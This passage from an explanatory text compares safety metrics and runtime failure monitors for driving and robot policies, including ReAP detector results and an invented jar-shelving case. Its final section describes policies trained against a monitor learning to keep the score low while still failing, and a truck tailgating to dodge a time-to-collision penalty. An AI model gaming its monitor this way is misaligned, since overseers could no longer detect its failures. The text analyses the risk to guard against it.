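Singh and colleagues tested more metrics but only checked whether they agree with each other, which is a weaker test. They compared 33 metrics, in 51 variants, on cars following other cars. Their data came from ordinary German highway traffic and from 1,366 recorded incidents, including 117 collisions. The average pair of metrics scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 (never agree) to 1 (always agree). The metrics also disagreed about which of five test cars was the least safe. So they can't all be valid, though agreement alone can't show which ones are wrong.

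Some pairs, however, gave almost identical results. MPrISM hardly differed from one variant of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances. When one car follows another and the reaction time is close to zero, the two metrics rest on nearly the same assumptions. An evaluator who used both would learn little more than by using one.

### Metrics that catch the same failures

One-by-one elimination can't detect this kind of duplication because it assesses each metric alone. For example, the 14 metrics kept in the left-turn analysis include both the brake threat number and the required braking from which it is calculated.

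Suppose a test set contains 100 failures. Monitor A catches 80 of them, B catches 75 and C catches 30. If the requirement is to catch at least 70, A and B survive and C doesn't. But 70 of B's 75 are failures that A also catches, whereas C shares only 12 of its 30 with A:

| Monitors | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| A | 80 |
| A or B | 80 + 5 = 85 |
| A or C | 80 + 18 = 98 |

Monitor C looked worst alone, but it complements A better than B does. Once the evaluator has A and C, B catches only two more failures. At 95% confidence, B might catch 2 to 11 failures per 100 that A misses, and C might catch 11 to 27.

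Joining monitors also adds false alarms. Suppose that in 10,000 real runs 100 fail, and that B raises a false alarm on 4% of the successes and C on 6%. If none of these coincide with A's false alarms, B adds 396 and C adds 594. With the dispatcher's figures, a loss of 200 per failure and a hand-over cost of 4, each averted failure saves 196:

| Added to A | Saved on failures | Lost on false alarms | Net |
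|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 × 196 = 980 | 396 × 4 = 1,584 | −604 |
| C | 18 × 196 = 3,528 | 594 × 4 = 2,376 | +1,152 |

Here C is worth adding but B isn't. Overlap among false alarms lowers the cost, though, because the dispatcher hands over a run only once. If half of B's false alarms fell on runs where A had already raised one, B would add only 198 false alarms, at a cost of 792, and would be worth adding.

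Real monitors show both outcomes. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, present a robot monitor with two parts. A detector judges from the current camera image whether a run is going wrong. A predictor estimates how the scene will look to the detector after the policy's next few actions, and the detector's scoring step rates that predicted scene. ReAP raises an alarm if either part crosses its threshold. These are the counts for two vision-language-action policies on simulated household tasks:

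| Alarm from | OpenVLA: failures caught (of 75) | OpenVLA: false alarms (of 75) | π₀: failures caught (of 60) | π₀: false alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predictor | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

With π₀, adding the predictor to the detector caught four more failures and raised one more false alarm. With OpenVLA, adding the detector to the predictor also caught four more failures, but it raised eight more false alarms, and balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The detector may still be worth adding to OpenVLA's predictor if failures have serious consequences, or because it raises some alarms earlier. The counts come from one training run and one threshold setting, so the small differences could be due to chance.

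### Three robot tasks and three winners

Liu and colleagues also compared ReAP with six earlier detectors on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and put cubes in a container, using a separately tuned policy for each task. They tested all the detectors on the same recorded runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the best earlier detector for each task in bold. The running times include the policy's own computation, about 67 milliseconds, for detectors that depend on it.

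| Detector | Cloth | Plates | Cubes | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (the policy's hidden states) | **68.8%** | 89.2% | 68.1% | 67 ms |
| LogpZO (novelty) | 65.0% | **89.3%** | 63.2% | 77 ms |
| FIPER (novelty and scattered actions) | 51.3% | 75.9% | **80.0%** | 225 ms |
| Random network distillation (novelty) | 66.4% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 83 ms |
| STAC (consistency of successive plans) | 61.3% | 72.1% | 54.6% | 224 ms |
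| ACCEL (uncertainty while generating actions) | 63.9% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 88 ms |
| ReAP, the authors' own method | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10 ms (detector), 81 ms (predictor) |

FIPER's results show most clearly the risk of choosing a detector by its performance on other tasks. It was the best earlier detector on cubes but little better than guessing on cloth. FIPER is also slow because it has to sample many alternative plans. If the robot needed an answer within 100 milliseconds, FIPER would be ruled out, and distillation, at 69.5%, would be the best earlier detector left for cubes. SAFE adds almost no computing time to the policy's own.

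The exact ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because each task had only 40 test runs. If half of them failed, judging one run differently would move balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, so LogpZO and SAFE effectively tied on plates. The paper's main measure also gives more credit for early alarms, weighting each detected failure by how much of the run was left. By that measure, SAFE was the best of the older detectors on both plates and cloth, and it beat ReAP on cloth.

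ReAP's own results need some caution because its developers chose the tasks and set up the competing methods. They tuned thresholds for most of the detectors on separate data, which is fair, but they changed SAFE's training labels. SAFE originally labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. Liu and colleagues used a label that rises from 0 to 1 during the run, because this makes alarms come earlier. On the simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the change lowered SAFE's balanced accuracy from 79.7% to 68.7%. ReAP scored 77.0%, so SAFE with its original labels would have beaten it on balanced accuracy, though with much later alarms.

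They also trained the detectors on seven simulated tasks and tested them on three others. Balanced accuracy ranged from 59% to 68%, even though the thresholds came from successful runs of the new tasks. A company with a new task will probably need to do its own comparison.

### Choosing on one set of runs and checking on another

Comparing many metrics on the same runs makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 worthless metrics, each of which raises alarms at random on half of runs. The best of them will typically show a balanced accuracy of about 65% if there are 20 failures and 20 successes, or about 55% if there are 200 of each, but it will average 50% on new runs.

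Tuning a threshold has the same effect. Yan and colleagues tried 40 thresholds for MPrISM and found that 0.8 seconds seemed to work best on their simulated trips. That is a reasonable starting point, but its accuracy on those trips slightly overestimates how accurate it would be on others.

The remedy is to keep some runs out of every choice. For the cube task, Liu and colleagues used 40 runs for training, 23 to choose settings, 20 successful ones to set thresholds and 40 for the final test. Anyone who picks a detector from their table has used those 40 test runs to choose it, and needs new runs to measure its performance.

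### An illustration: putting jars on a shelf

This case and its numbers are invented. A company has used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a robot arm to move glass jars from a crate to a shelf. A run fails if the jar isn't on the shelf within 60 seconds or if the gripper exceeds a force limit. The company will use the arm if at most 2% of runs fail without an alarm early enough for a person to step in. The policy receives camera images and force readings, and chooses one action at a time, ten times a second.

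Before deployment, computing time hardly matters. A metric must describe this finished policy, have evidence of validity on real hardware, use data that the company has or can collect, and give a value that can be compared with a limit. Eight candidates come from earlier sections:

| Candidate before deployment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | Keep | Counts what the company wants to avoid |
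| Average peak force in the worst 5% of runs | Keep | Shows how bad the worst runs are |
| Average return | Discard | Can hide how often runs fail |
| Share of steps above the force limit | Discard | Repeats part of the failure count |
| Forecast from the simulator alone | Discard | The policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors |
| Estimate from an older controller's logs | Discard | That controller never took most of the policy's actions |
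| Variation between training runs | Discard | Describes the algorithm, not this policy |
| Mean boundary repulsion | Discard | Has support only from small grid worlds |

A metric for the runtime monitor must meet different requirements. It must produce a score within 100 milliseconds, using inputs that the policy and sensors supply. The score must indicate failure, and successful runs alone must be enough to set a threshold.

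| Candidate at runtime | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure score learned from hidden states | Keep | Fast, and has worked on real robots |
| Novelty of the camera image | Keep | Fast, and needs no recorded failures |
| Warning at 80% of the force limit | Keep | Uses a sensor the arm already has |
| Consistency of successive plans | Discard | The policy doesn't plan ahead |
| Energy score | Discard | Needs a different kind of policy |
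| Disagreement among five policies | Discard | Means training four more, and they may disagree over equally good grasps |
| Vision-language model watching the video | Discard | Takes seconds, and a jar falls in less than one |
| Safety margin | Discard | Measures the cost of a wrong action, not its probability |
| Entropy of the action probabilities | Discard | Is high whenever two grasps are equally good |

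Some of these verdicts are judgement calls, like those Westhofen and colleagues had to make. For example, entropy takes almost no computation, so a careful engineer might keep it until there are data.

The engineers train the failure score and set all three thresholds on one set of runs. They then compare the monitors on 40 other failures and 400 other successes, counting an alarm as correct only if a person would have had time to stop the arm:

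| Alarm from | Failures caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure score | 28 | 20 |
| Novelty | 24 | 24 |
| Force warning | 12 | 4 |
| Failure score or novelty | 31 | 36 |
| Failure score or force warning | 37 | 23 |
| Any of the three | 38 | 39 |

The force warning is the weakest monitor alone but the best addition to the failure score, because it catches jars that jam out of the camera's view. Adding novelty to this pair would catch one more failure but raise 16 more false alarms, so the engineers leave it out.

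The company chose this pair because it did well on those 40 failures, so it still needs to test the pair on new runs. It runs the arm 1,000 times under normal working conditions. The monitor records its alarms but doesn't stop the arm, so every run ends as it would have without intervention.

The arm fails on 40 runs, or 4%, with an upper bound of 5.2% at 95% confidence, so it clearly misses the company's standard without a monitor. The monitor gives a timely alarm on 32 of the 40 failures, or 80%, down from 93% in the comparison that selected it. The company's standard applies to the other eight failures, which make up 0.8% of all runs. The upper bound on that rate is 1.4%, which meets the limit of 2%.

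There are also 58 false alarms, so a person would have to attend to 90 runs in 1,000. The company has to decide whether the arm is still worth using if it needs a person that often, and whether the peak force in the worst 50 runs is tolerable. It should also stage some alarms to check that people step in fast enough.

### Training on the metric

If the company now retrains the arm with a penalty whenever the failure score is high, the arm can learn to fail less often, or its hidden states can change so that the score stays low while the arm fails as often as before. The average score falls in both cases, so it no longer shows whether the arm has improved.

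The same can happen with traffic metrics. Westhofen and colleagues list minimizing a metric during training as one of its possible uses. Suppose the doughnut truck gets a penalty whenever its time to collision drops below 2 seconds. It could avoid the penalty by matching another car's speed at a gap of 2 metres, as in the earlier example of an infinite time to collision. A long time to collision usually meant safety before training, when few drivers did this, but afterwards it might mean tailgating. A metric that played no part in training, such as the time the truck would take to reach the other car's current position, would expose the problem. At 20 metres per second, that time would be 0.1 seconds.

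Ordinary training can also weaken a metric by accident, as happened to token entropy in Hathidara's experiments. Selecting policies by a metric causes a milder form of the same problem. If the company saves 50 versions of the arm's policy and installs the one with the fewest alarms, it may get the version that fails least or the one whose failures the monitor is most likely to miss.

The company should therefore keep its monitor out of both training and selection where it can, and retest it after every update.
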